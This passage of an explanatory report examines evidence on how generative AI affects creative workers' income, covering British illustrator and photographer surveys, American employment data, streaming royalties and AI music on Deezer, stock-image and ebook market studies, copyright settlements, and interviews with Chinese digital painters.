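| A request to deliver faster | 27% |

Like translators, illustrators can't always tell why a client stopped hiring them. The 46% could be too high if they blame AI for ordinary budget cuts, or too low if they never hear about covers that publishers generated with AI. The 62% and the 36% are more reliable in this respect, because illustrators can read the brief and don't have to guess anyone's motives.

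Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, writes that the 36% were hired to copy AI art, but some of them may have been asked and refused. Those who accept are in much the same position as translators who correct machine drafts, since the client supplies the picture and pays them to fix it. The published results don't make clear whether redrawing also pays less than drawing.

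The survey question seems to count anyone who has ever lost a job to AI, so the share would grow even if the number of illustrators newly affected each year stayed the same. The 14-point rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that illustrators are losing work faster. If the same illustrators had answered both surveys, about a fifth of those unaffected in 2025 (14 of every 68) would have lost work for the first time by the next one.

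They were probably not the same illustrators. The Association of Illustrators' invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked readers to share the survey with their creative networks and said the results would support campaigning and talks with government. It also mentioned reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use of artists' work before the first question. The invitation asked people unaffected by AI to respond as well, but an illustrator who had just lost a client to Midjourney had more reason to spend ten minutes answering.

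A change in the share of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group can't explain the whole rise in reported losses from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 60% of these respondents had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others, which implies that the group made up about 42% of the sample. Even if the 2025 survey had reached nobody from this group, the 2026 rates would have produced a figure of 36%, which is still above 32%. Other differences between the two sets of respondents might explain the whole rise.

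Among illustrators who knew they had lost work and could estimate its value, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the past 12 months, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, or 20 to 40% of £12,500, the median self-employed income in the 2024 survey of British visual artists. The AOI warns against attributing all of illustrators' difficulties to AI and, according to 新京报, also cites the weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets.

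### Photographers with bigger losses and higher incomes

The Association of Photographers surveyed its members in early 2025 and January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% had lost work to AI in both years, while the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900. But PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year.

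These results can all be true, because a reported loss is the difference between what a photographer earned and what she thinks she would have earned without AI. Suppose ten photographers each earned £60,000 last year. This year, six lose commissions to AI and earn £50,000 each, while the other four win large campaigns and earn £90,000 each. Average income rises by 10%, to £66,000, although most of them earn less. If the same six lost more next year, the share affected would still be 60%.

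Average income can also rise when people who earn less than average leave the profession. A photographer who gave up after losing her clients, for example, was unlikely to answer the 2026 survey.

The number of images that respondents licensed fell by 65%, which is harder to explain. If licences had been their only income, they would have had to earn about three times as much per image for that income to rise by 10% (1.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 3.1). It is more likely that they earned much of their money in other ways, or that a few photographers with very large numbers of images dominated the count.

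The unchanged 58% is also doubtful. In an earlier statement, the Association of Photographers described the first 58% as photographers "affected" by generative AI, which could include people who had lost no commissions. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* reports 30% losing commissioned work in September 2024 and an increase of "21 per cent" by February 2025. The February figure would be 36% if the increase is relative, or 51% if it is in percentage points, and neither matches the 58%.

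The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) wrongly states that members' income is "down by 142%", which would make it negative. The 142% is the increase in the average reported loss.

Even that increase may be much too large. The association's 2025 estimate of total losses, £43.2 million, is £14,400 multiplied by all 3,000 members, including students and affiliated businesses. The 2026 estimate for the whole profession, £1,012 million, is £34,900 multiplied by 58% of Britain's roughly 50,000 photographers. So £14,400 appears to be the average loss per member, while £34,900 appears to be the average per affected photographer. If so, the comparable figure for 2026 is about £20,200 (58% of £34,900), and the average loss rose by about 41%.

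About 600 members answered the 2026 survey, so about 350 reported losing work. The share of all members who lost work could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 2,400 who didn't answer had lost any, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. It is even weaker evidence about the other 47,000 photographers in Britain, because the association's members include photographers who shoot global advertising campaigns, and their clients are very different from a wedding photographer's.

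### The claim that one creative job in three has gone

In January 2026 the two associations published a joint report, *Brave New World?*, with the Independent Society of Musicians, the Society of Authors and the performers' union Equity. According to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, the report combines the organisations' own surveys, which had about 10,000 respondents in total. It doesn't independently confirm the associations' findings, because it includes the photographers' figures given above and the earlier result that about a third of illustrators had lost work. The large number of respondents reduces random error but not bias from self-selection, since each organisation mostly heard from people who chose to answer.

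The report's most alarming figure has been published in two versions. Graphic Competitions' *Justice For Creators In The Age Of Generative AI* says that one in three creative jobs "has been lost to AI", while Particle News' *UK creatives unveil AI report urging statutory licensing* describes them as "at risk". The first isn't credible. The photographers' press release puts British creative employment at more than 2.4 million jobs, so a third would be about 800,000, and a loss that large would be obvious in official statistics. The figure may have started as the share of illustrators who had lost at least one commission, which is a far smaller loss than a job.

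Some other findings concern fears and beliefs. Nearly three-quarters of musicians said that unregulated AI threatened their ability to make a living, and 99% of creators said that AI companies had used their work without consent. The musicians' answers are evidence of job insecurity, the perceived threat of losing work that one still has, rather than of lost income.

### American artists' earnings, jobs and hours

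Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University and a researcher at the polling company Gallup, examined whether the artistic occupations most exposed to language models did worse after ChatGPT's release than the least exposed ones. His study, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), used official data that don't depend on artists' opinions about their clients. The *Journal of Cultural Economics* published it in 2026.

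He combined data from three surveys. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a government survey of employers, provided the number of payroll jobs in each occupation and their wages. The American Community Survey, a household survey, added self-employed artists and their earnings. The data from both covered 2017 to 2024. Data on AI use came from Gallup's panel, which questioned the same workers repeatedly between 2023 and 2025.

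For exposure, Makridis used the task-based scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. In a version for Gallup, Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, lists some of them:

| Occupation | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers, directors, disc jockeys | About 0.50 |
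| Choreographers and craft artists | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

He used a form of difference-in-differences that uses the whole range of scores instead of two groups. If ChatGPT had harmed artists, animators should have fallen behind actors after 2022, and composers should have fallen even further behind.

Earnings showed no such pattern, with estimates close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. In the household survey, the more exposed artists earned a little more in 2023, but part of that gain disappeared in 2024. Some versions of the analysis found weaker job growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023, while others did not. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis points out that employers can change hiring and contracts faster than wages, so early harm would probably appear in employment.

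Working hours changed more clearly than earnings. The more exposed artists worked longer hours from 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. Makridis suggests that AI may have led to more drafts, experiments and coordination without higher pay. If so, artists' hourly pay may have fallen even though their annual earnings held up. For example, an animator who works 5% more hours and earns 1% more in total makes almost 4% less per hour.

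But the change began too early for AI to explain it well. Almost all of the extra hours in 2022 came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. Image generators were available earlier that year, but the exposure scores measure what language models can do. Something else had probably begun to lengthen composers' and animators' hours relative to dancers'. That may have continued afterwards, so the later figures may not measure AI's effect either.

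The study's language-model scores also limit what it can show about illustrators, whose clients are more likely to use image generators. Makridis's method detects only differences between occupations with high and low scores, so it would show no effect if image generators hurt both groups equally.

The least exposed artists are also an awkward comparison group. Dancers and actors lost work when stages closed during the pandemic, and their recovery would make animators and composers look worse by comparison. The 2023 actors' strike had the opposite effect, at least on actors. The two effects may partly cancel out, but are unlikely to do so exactly.

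W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an article from Makridis's own university, sums up the research as "Jobs stayed, tasks changed", which is more confident than the employment results allow. Makridis says in the same article that the errors around his earnings estimates were high and that the study covers only the early days of generative AI. The study is also slower to detect changes because the employer survey pools answers collected over three years, so its 2024 figures include some answers from before ChatGPT's release.

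In the Gallup panel, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists used it mostly to develop ideas, automate small tasks and gather information. Frequent users reported more job satisfaction but also more burnout. Most of that pattern disappeared when Makridis followed the same people over time, so it probably reflects who uses AI and what jobs they have more than AI's effects on them.

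### More than 200,000 jobs lost in media and the arts

More recent payroll figures look much worse. Joseph Politano, who writes the economics newsletter Apricitas, calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. He finds comparable declines in media employment only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and the United States wasn't in a general recession this time.

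Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the industry's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Together they account for about four-fifths of the decline. Politano says that nobody can easily prove how many of the losses AI caused, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it. He thinks the clearest sign of its influence is that every branch of digital media lost jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing.

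This comparison works like difference-in-differences, with concerts and theatres as the unaffected group, but the two groups differ in more than their exposure to AI. Viewers have moved from television to videos by amateurs and social media personalities, which hurts studios but not concert halls. Live entertainment was also recovering from the pandemic for part of the period.

Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) found a similar decline in another source, the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. After late 2022, employment in information industries that rely on copyright fell relative to other industries. The data run from 2018 to 2024, so they confirm that the decline began early, but they do not make its cause any clearer.

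Politano and Makridis contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Politano counts everyone on an industry's payroll, including a studio's accountants and electricians, while Makridis counts people by occupation, including an animator who works for a bank. Makridis compares artists with one another, so a slump that hit them all equally would not show up in his results. Politano's figures also extend well over a year beyond Makridis's.

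### An increase in job postings

Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), which also supplied the earlier figures on AI use by task, reports that "Creative hiring is up". It counted about 10,500 American job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8%.

The comparison provides almost no evidence of a trend because the two counts came from different sources. The first used postings from the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe switched to data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects job advertisements. The first collection had about 28,000 postings that mentioned creative software, and 10,500 of them (38%) were for creative professionals. The second had about 25,000, of which 45% were for creative professionals. A slightly different mix of websites or a different time of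 year could easily produce an 8% difference between the two counts.

Even a real increase in postings would be compatible with Politano's figures, because a studio that loses ten designers and advertises for five adds five to Adobe's count while its payroll shrinks. Adobe acknowledges that postings aren't hires and says that its study doesn't predict long-term employment.

### Whom each kind of evidence misses

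Official statistics could miss most of what the British surveys describe. Employer surveys, including the payroll figures that Politano uses, leave out freelancers. Makridis uses household data, which include the self-employed but classify people by their current or most recent work, so an illustrator who becomes a teaching assistant soon disappears from the artists' average.

The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that, in a survey by the directory Hireillo, median earnings rose among full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States but fell among part-timers. *Hireillo’s new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline*, from downthetubes, adds that fewer respondents worked full time in 2024 than in 2022. When low earners leave full-time work, the full-time median can rise even if nobody gets a pay rise. For example, if five full-time illustrators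 earn £16,000, £20,000, £24,000, £28,000 and £32,000, and the two lowest earners take other jobs and draw in the evenings, the full-time median rises from £24,000 to £28,000.

The British surveys have the opposite bias if people who have lost work are more likely to respond. They also count an illustrator who lost one small job the same as one who lost half her income. A result of 46% could therefore reflect only a small fall in total earnings, which a study like Makridis's could easily fail to detect.

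AI has very likely cost a considerable number of British illustrators and photographers some paid work, since freelance platforms' records, which don't rely on self-reports, show similar losses. The evidence isn't enough to estimate what share of the profession was affected or how much money they lost. Makridis's results make a general collapse in American artists' earnings by 2024 unlikely, but they don't rule out serious losses among illustrators in particular, and they don't cover the effects of the much stronger tools of 2026.

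### How much the other causes explain

Explanations other than AI are strongest for film. Streaming companies ordered an exceptional number of series while competing for subscribers, then began to cut back in 2022, before AI could produce a usable scene. Writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023. The strikes explain that year's drop, but not why employment was even lower in the summer of 2026, when Politano puts it lower than at any time since the 2008 recession. Fewer orders could explain this, as could studios moving production abroad, since American employment figures don't include crews there. AI is a more plausible cause of the latest losses than of the early ones, but the 100,000 jobs lost in film don't measure its effect.

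Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades as readers and advertisers moved online, so any effect of AI would show up as publishing jobs disappearing faster than before. A loss of 70,000 jobs over four years is 17,500 a year. If the industry had already been losing 15,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), AI and all other new causes together would account for only 2,500 a year.

Graphic design, broadcasting and streaming fit the AI explanation better, because Politano finds that their employment had been fairly stable before the recent downturn. Design fits best, since companies can use AI to generate simple layouts and images themselves. The evidence for AI's effect is therefore most persuasive in sectors that account for only a small part of the 200,000.

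British illustrators faced a weak economy and tight creative budgets, according to their association. A shortage of money would explain lower fees and fewer commissions, but not why 62% of respondents found AI-generated images in their briefs. Tight budgets can also lead clients to use AI. A publisher that would have paid £500 for a cover in a good year may try a generator only when its budget shrinks, and may not go back to commissioning when the money returns. In that case, there is no single correct figure for the share of the loss due to AI.

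### Records that could separate AI from other causes

The most useful records would come from clients. A publisher that commissions fewer covers because business is bad should also publish fewer books, while one that replaces illustrators with AI would publish about as many as before. Counting covers by origin, from 2019 onwards and across many publishers, would distinguish the two causes without relying on illustrators' guesses. For film, the equivalent measure is the number of people employed per hour of finished drama, which stays roughly the same when series are cancelled but falls when AI does the work of animators or editors. Counting crews in other countries too would show how many jobs had moved abroad.

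To measure AI's effect on incomes, researchers would need tax records that follow the same self-employed people for years, including after they leave the profession. The closest data come from Denmark. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that linked workers' answers about chatbots to administrative records of their pay and hours. The study found effects very close to zero on both, even though workplaces that adopted chatbots had reorganised tasks and created new roles.

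The Danish approach compares people by whether they use chatbots, but an illustrator who never uses AI can still lose commissions because her clients do. To adapt the approach to illustrators, researchers would have to link each freelancer's invoices to her clients' use of AI, then check whether her income fell further from clients that adopted it than from those that didn't. This would also control for much of the effect of a weak economy, provided the clients that adopted AI weren't simply the ones with the least money.

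## Songs, stock images and books sold beside generated work

Creators can lose income to AI even if no client stops hiring them. Songwriters on streaming services, photographers with stock-image libraries and novelists who publish through Amazon all sell finished work from catalogues to which anyone can add generated work. The records of freelance platforms can't show this loss because nobody cancels a commission. The size of the loss depends much more on what buyers choose and how the platform divides the money than on the number of generated works.

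### How streaming services divide royalties

Most streaming services put part of each month's revenue into a royalty pool and divide it pro rata, which means in proportion to streams:

payment per stream = royalty pool ÷ all streams

If the pool is €1 million and listeners play 100 million streams, each stream pays 1 cent. A musician with 50,000 streams brings in €500, which she may have to share with a record company. If generated songs take 2% of all streams, human musicians are left with €980,000, which is 2% less in total. The loss depends on how often people play generated songs, however many are uploaded, because a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool.

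The loss may be spread very unevenly. If people listen to generated songs in addition to their usual music, each stream pays 0.98 cents and every musician loses 2%. If they listen to generated songs instead of human ones, each stream still pays 1 cent, and only the musicians who lost listeners earn less. A pianist who records quiet music for studying could lose half her income while a famous singer loses nothing. The example also assumes that the royalty pool is fixed, but it would grow if generated songs attracted new subscribers.

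Pooling also rewards fraud. The law firm Venable (2026) describes how people upload automated content in bulk and use bots to play it, which diverts royalties from real musicians. This helps explain why people upload thousands of songs that few listeners will hear.

### Generated songs on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. The table combines Deezer's latest figures, from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), with earlier ones from WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

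| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | Not given |
| Later in 2025 | More than 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. It doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. If it excludes 85% of the streams of generated tracks, the rest make up only about 0.15 to 0.45% of the streams that earn royalties. Human musicians would then lose between €1,500 and €4,500 from a royalty pool of €1 million.

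These figures also show that generated music isn't the main source of fraud on Deezer. Even if it had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, it would account for only about a third of the fraudulent streams.

Other services may lose more to generated music than Deezer does. Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users are less likely to come across them. It reports that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one generated track in their library (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), but such tracks could still be a very small share of their listening. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

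### The forecast for 2028

CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a much gloomier forecast. Its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) forecasts that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. The research behind the forecast, PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), estimates a loss for music of €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

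Royalties have risen since then. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that the societies' worldwide collections grew by about 11% to a record, helped by an exceptional boost from the American licensing body MLC. According to Houghton (2026), in *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report*, Goldman Sachs has raised its growth forecast for the music industry, citing higher streaming prices, devoted fans and live music.

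Growth in creators' revenue doesn't refute the forecast, because PMP Strategy compared revenue in 2028 with what it would have been that year without generative AI, not with revenue in 2024. If revenue would have grown from 100 to 140 without AI, a 24% loss would leave it at about 106, which is still an increase.

The listening figures are a better test, and so far they don't support a streaming loss this large. Under the pro-rata rule, human musicians would lose 24% of their streaming royalties only if generated songs took 24% of paid streams, which is more than fifty times the highest estimate for Deezer above. Larger losses could come from music libraries, which sell background tracks for videos and advertisements. PMP Strategy expected generated music to make up around 60% of these libraries' revenue by 2028, and Deezer's data don't cover the libraries.

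### A stock-image marketplace that admitted AI

Generated work has taken a much larger share of sales in stock images. By May 2025, Adobe's library held 313 million generated images and 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). British photographers have reported licensing far fewer images, but a survey can't show whether generated images replaced theirs.

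Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used a better method. They studied a large marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would allow generated images if sellers labelled them. The marketplace did not allow generated images in "editorial" content, such as pictures showing real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time in searches such as "tennis ball" with changes in searches for brands such as Starbucks. They collected 1,841 search terms, which returned about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers.

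Every image cost the same, so sellers couldn't compete on price. Buyers paid a monthly subscription, and the seller received 33% of the price per image. On a $30 plan for ten images, that was $1 each time a subscriber used one.

The revised results, in Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, show a larger market with fewer human-made images:

| Outcome | Change relative to markets closed to AI |
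|---|---|
| New images, all kinds | +136% |
| New human-made images | −15% |
| Active sellers, all kinds | +47% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −29% |
| Sales, all kinds | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −28% |

A market that would have sold 100 human-made images would now sell about 72, along with 110 generated ones. Because the number of human sellers also fell by 29%, average sales per remaining seller hardly changed. The remaining sellers may still have lost sales. The quality of human-made images rose slightly, which suggests that weaker sellers left. Those who stayed had probably sold more than average before, so selling the old average would be a decline for them.

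The exact percentages are uncertain. The 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39% instead of 82%. The researchers also observed only whether an image had ever sold, so a photograph licensed 500 times counted the same as one licensed once. If sellers displaced by AI began photographing brands instead, the comparison markets would have grown, making the human losses look larger than they were.

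In the six months after the marketplace announced the new policy, but before it put the policy into practice, uploads of human-made images fell by about 14% relative to the brand markets. Some sellers may have given up in anticipation, but the two kinds of market may also have begun to diverge for another reason.

In 2025 the researchers estimated that generated images had increased variety by 28 to 35%. In the revised study, they instead find that generated images cluster around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, while human sellers have moved into niches. Legal requirements may also have protected some human sellers. In the 2025 version, uploads of human-made images fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable, and by about 23% elsewhere.

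Generated images can discourage artists even where they compete mainly for attention. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a major image generator launched, illustrators who hadn't made AI their main tool posted less, and illustrations got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style across its pictures.

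### Three times as many new books

Amazon's monthly ebook releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, so about two-thirds of the late-2025 releases were additional to the earlier level. For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books. It found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in more than 60% of new releases during 2025, which is close to the share of additional books.

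Reimers and Waldfogel mainly judged quality by how many readers had rated a book, which measures popularity more than literary merit. After adjusting for category and publication date, books containing AI text had about 61% fewer ratings and lower star ratings, though both gaps narrowed over time. The large increase in new books raised the number of moderately popular books below the top 200 in each category and month, but didn't improve the top 200 themselves.

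In eight narrow categories, authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. A later version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that their output of books without AI remained stable. These authors didn't show the withdrawal seen among stock-image sellers, but their output doesn't measure their income, since an author can publish as much as before and sell fewer copies.

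Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, used actual sales data for 14,419 mostly self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers. They found that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. By those figures, revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

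Much of that fall may be due to the books' age rather than AI. The sample contains only novels published since January 2023, so at first they were at most a few weeks old, and by the end some were three years old. Most novels sell best soon after publication, so average revenue would have fallen as the share of older books grew.

A fairer comparison counts only each novel's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. By this measure, revenue per title for novels without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between those published in 2023 and those published in 2025. It rose by 35% in the eighth genre (fantasy, supernatural and horror), where AI text had arrived last and was least common. This supports the idea that generated novels take sales from human ones, but the comparison covers only eight genres, and revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell.

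Human-written novels also had a smaller lead over generated ones in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Kindle Unlimited pays authors from a shared pool, as streaming services pay musicians, so each generated novel that subscribers borrow leaves less money for everyone else.

### Crowding out, lower prices and who gains

Crowding out means human creators sell or produce less because generated work replaces theirs. The evidence is strongest in stock images, where sales of human-made work fell while the whole market grew. In books, the number of human-written titles has held up, but revenue per title seems to have fallen.

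A fall in prices is a separate effect, and it is hard to observe in streaming and stock images because the platform sets the terms. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that prices on a Chinese platform for art commissions fell after image generators appeared, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue. Most of the new demand came from individuals with simple needs, and established artists got most of the benefit. This is evidence that cheaper work can bring in new customers, as in the earlier example of the self-publishing novelist, though the evidence dates from the first generation of tools.

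Buyers gain from lower prices and more choice. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. In the May 2026 version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that books containing AI raised the consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The gain is small given that releases tripled, because most of the extra books found hardly any readers. The estimate treats the supply of human-written books as fixed, so it would be too high if competition from AI eventually led good authors to write less.

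Some new creators have done very well, though such cases are rare. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that eight novels with substantial AI text, published under one author name, brought in $1.7 million from readers before Amazon's commission. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says the effect on sellers of images is "more tricky" than the benefit to buyers, since some sell more by using AI while less competitive sellers are forced out.

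### Whether human work earns a premium

Human-made books earn more than generated ones, mostly because they sell more copies. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, novels without AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 72.5% of revenue, while novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 11.3% of revenue. The human novels earned about twice as much per title but only about 8% more per copy.

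The price gap across all ebooks is much wider, with human-written books averaging $16.53 and those containing AI averaging $7.93. But the two groups cover different subjects, and AI is especially common in travel and computing books, so the gap doesn't measure how much human authorship adds to a book's price.

Authors who use AI also tend to have been less successful before they adopted it, so the most convincing comparison is between books by the same author. Reimers and Waldfogel found that in 2023 an author's AI books received about 35% fewer ratings than their other books, and the gap shrank over the next two years. Across all authors, more than half of the difference in ratings between AI books and other books came from differences between the authors themselves.

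Amazon doesn't tell readers which books contain AI-generated material, so these figures can't show that readers pay extra for human authorship. The stock-image marketplace did label generated images, and buyers chose them in large numbers at the same price. This is evidence against a strong general preference for human work, at least among businesses that need a picture for an article. A few buyers might have paid more for a photograph, but they couldn't because the price was fixed.

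In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted AI music to be labelled, and 41% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter out fully generated tracks. Most streaming users (74%) believed they had none in their playlists, but in Deezer's 2025 survey 97% of people failed a listening test with two generated songs and one human one. Lay readers also showed no clear preference for human writing in blind comparisons of prose. If people can't recognise human work, creators can charge more for it only when it carries a label buyers trust.

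Some businesses are trying to provide that assurance. Woodbridge and O'Hare note in *Dream Machine* (2026) that the music shop Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026, and Deezer has promised to add a switch by the end of the year that removes generated tracks from search results. The number of subscribers who use it will be better evidence than a survey, although it won't show whether they would pay more.

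### Payments from AI companies

The largest known payment to creators is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before lawyers' fees. An author who splits the money equally with her publisher gets a single payment of less than $1,500 per book. Books without a timely American copyright registration didn't qualify, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors.

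The settlement didn't pay authors for competition from generated books. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which American law allows without permission or payment, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

Record companies have made licensing deals with the AI music companies they had sued. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music reached agreements with Udio and Suno the following month. The companies didn't publish the sums, so outsiders can't calculate the payment per artist. A musician's payment also depends on her contract with the record company and on whether she agrees to let a generator use her voice or songs.

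Stock-image libraries have also paid artists for the use of their work in training AI. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) describes Shutterstock's plan for a "Contributor Fund" to pay artists whose work had trained OpenAI's software. Such payments are likely to be tiny per image because the catalogues are so large. If an AI company paid artists $10 million for a catalogue of 500 million images, each image would earn 2 cents, compared with $1 for a single use under the subscription described above.

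Future payments in the United States depend heavily on the courts. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026) reports that all of the American music industry's copyright suits against AI companies depend on whether training is fair use. One test is whether the new use harms the market for the original. In a 2025 case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a flood of competing generated works could decide the question, but that the authors suing had produced no evidence of one. The studies of stock images and novels now provide some evidence. If courts find it persuasive, AI companies will need licences for more of their training data, though creators and companies would still have to agree on a price.

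## Seventeen Chinese painters interviewed every year from 2021 to 2025

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports yearly interviews with seventeen Chinese digital painters from 2021, before image generators reached the public, to 2025. Repeated interviews can show how artists' views of their own work change as AI takes over parts of it, which sales records and income surveys can't. Most of the painters were first curious about AI, then contemptuous of it, and later used it regularly. By 2025 they had very different views of what was left for them to do.

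### Who took part and what changed around them

The researchers recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34 through posts on Chinese social media in 2021. All made two-dimensional pictures in programs such as Photoshop. Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Two researchers interviewed each painter online once a year for 60 to 90 minutes, using the same list of questions every time. By 2025, 14 were still taking part, and 13 had given an interview every year.

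Interviewers asked the painters the same questions every year, but generative AI changed over that time. In 2021 the painters knew it mainly as avatar makers, retouching features and filters that redid a photograph in another style. From 2022 it increasingly meant programs that make pictures from a user's description, so some of the change in the painters' opinions is a response to different products.

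*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes a yearly questionnaire in which the painters rated their attitude to using AI in creative work from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive).

| Year | Painters interviewed | Average rating | Typical use or reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.2 | Trying free apps for fun |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.2 | A few experiments, mostly followed by rejection |
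| 2023 | 15 | 5.1 | Collecting generated images as references |
| 2024 | 14 | 8.1 | Backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts for clients |
| 2025 | 14 | 7.6 | Regular use, with more doubts about pay and authorship |

### From a toy to a production tool

The researchers identify the painters by number. In 2021, P3 called AI a toy. P5 spent an afternoon trying a couple of apps, asked for a warrior and got something that only vaguely resembled one.

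A year later the painters rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but they liked it less. AI-generated pictures were everywhere on the art forums, and P1 thought they all looked the same. Some painters also objected for reasons other than quality. P5 argued that she bases a drawing of a forest on a place where she has been, whereas AI calculates what a forest statistically looks like. P2 said that a company training AI on her drawings without asking was stealing her future opportunities.

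By 2023 AI-generated pictures had improved, and P6 was saving generated comic characters on her phone for their colour schemes. Words like "ugly" and "trash" appeared 155 times in the 2022 interviews and 34 times in 2023. Professionals were also under pressure from the people around them. P10, who started the study as a hobbyist and had a job at a large game company by 2024, said he had to use AI because his colleagues did. AI finished in a minute what took him ten days. He still thought his own work looked better, but said this didn't matter. P15 used AI to turn a general idea into a rough sketch, then discussed the sketch with the client.

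The painters had accepted AI for particular tasks but not as an author. They still chose among its results, corrected them and took responsibility for the finished picture. Their average rating for the importance of settling who owns the copyright in AI-generated work rose from 7.8 in 2021 to 9.6 in 2024 and remained there in 2025.

Meng and colleagues compared only five professionals with three hobbyists. In 2025 the professionals rated AI at close to 8 on average and the hobbyists at around 6. The eight were chosen partly because their status had stayed the same throughout, which excluded P7 and P8, who were professionals in 2021 but no longer were by 2023. The professionals' average therefore covers only people who had remained professionals, and they had more reason to be positive.

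### Four painters in 2025

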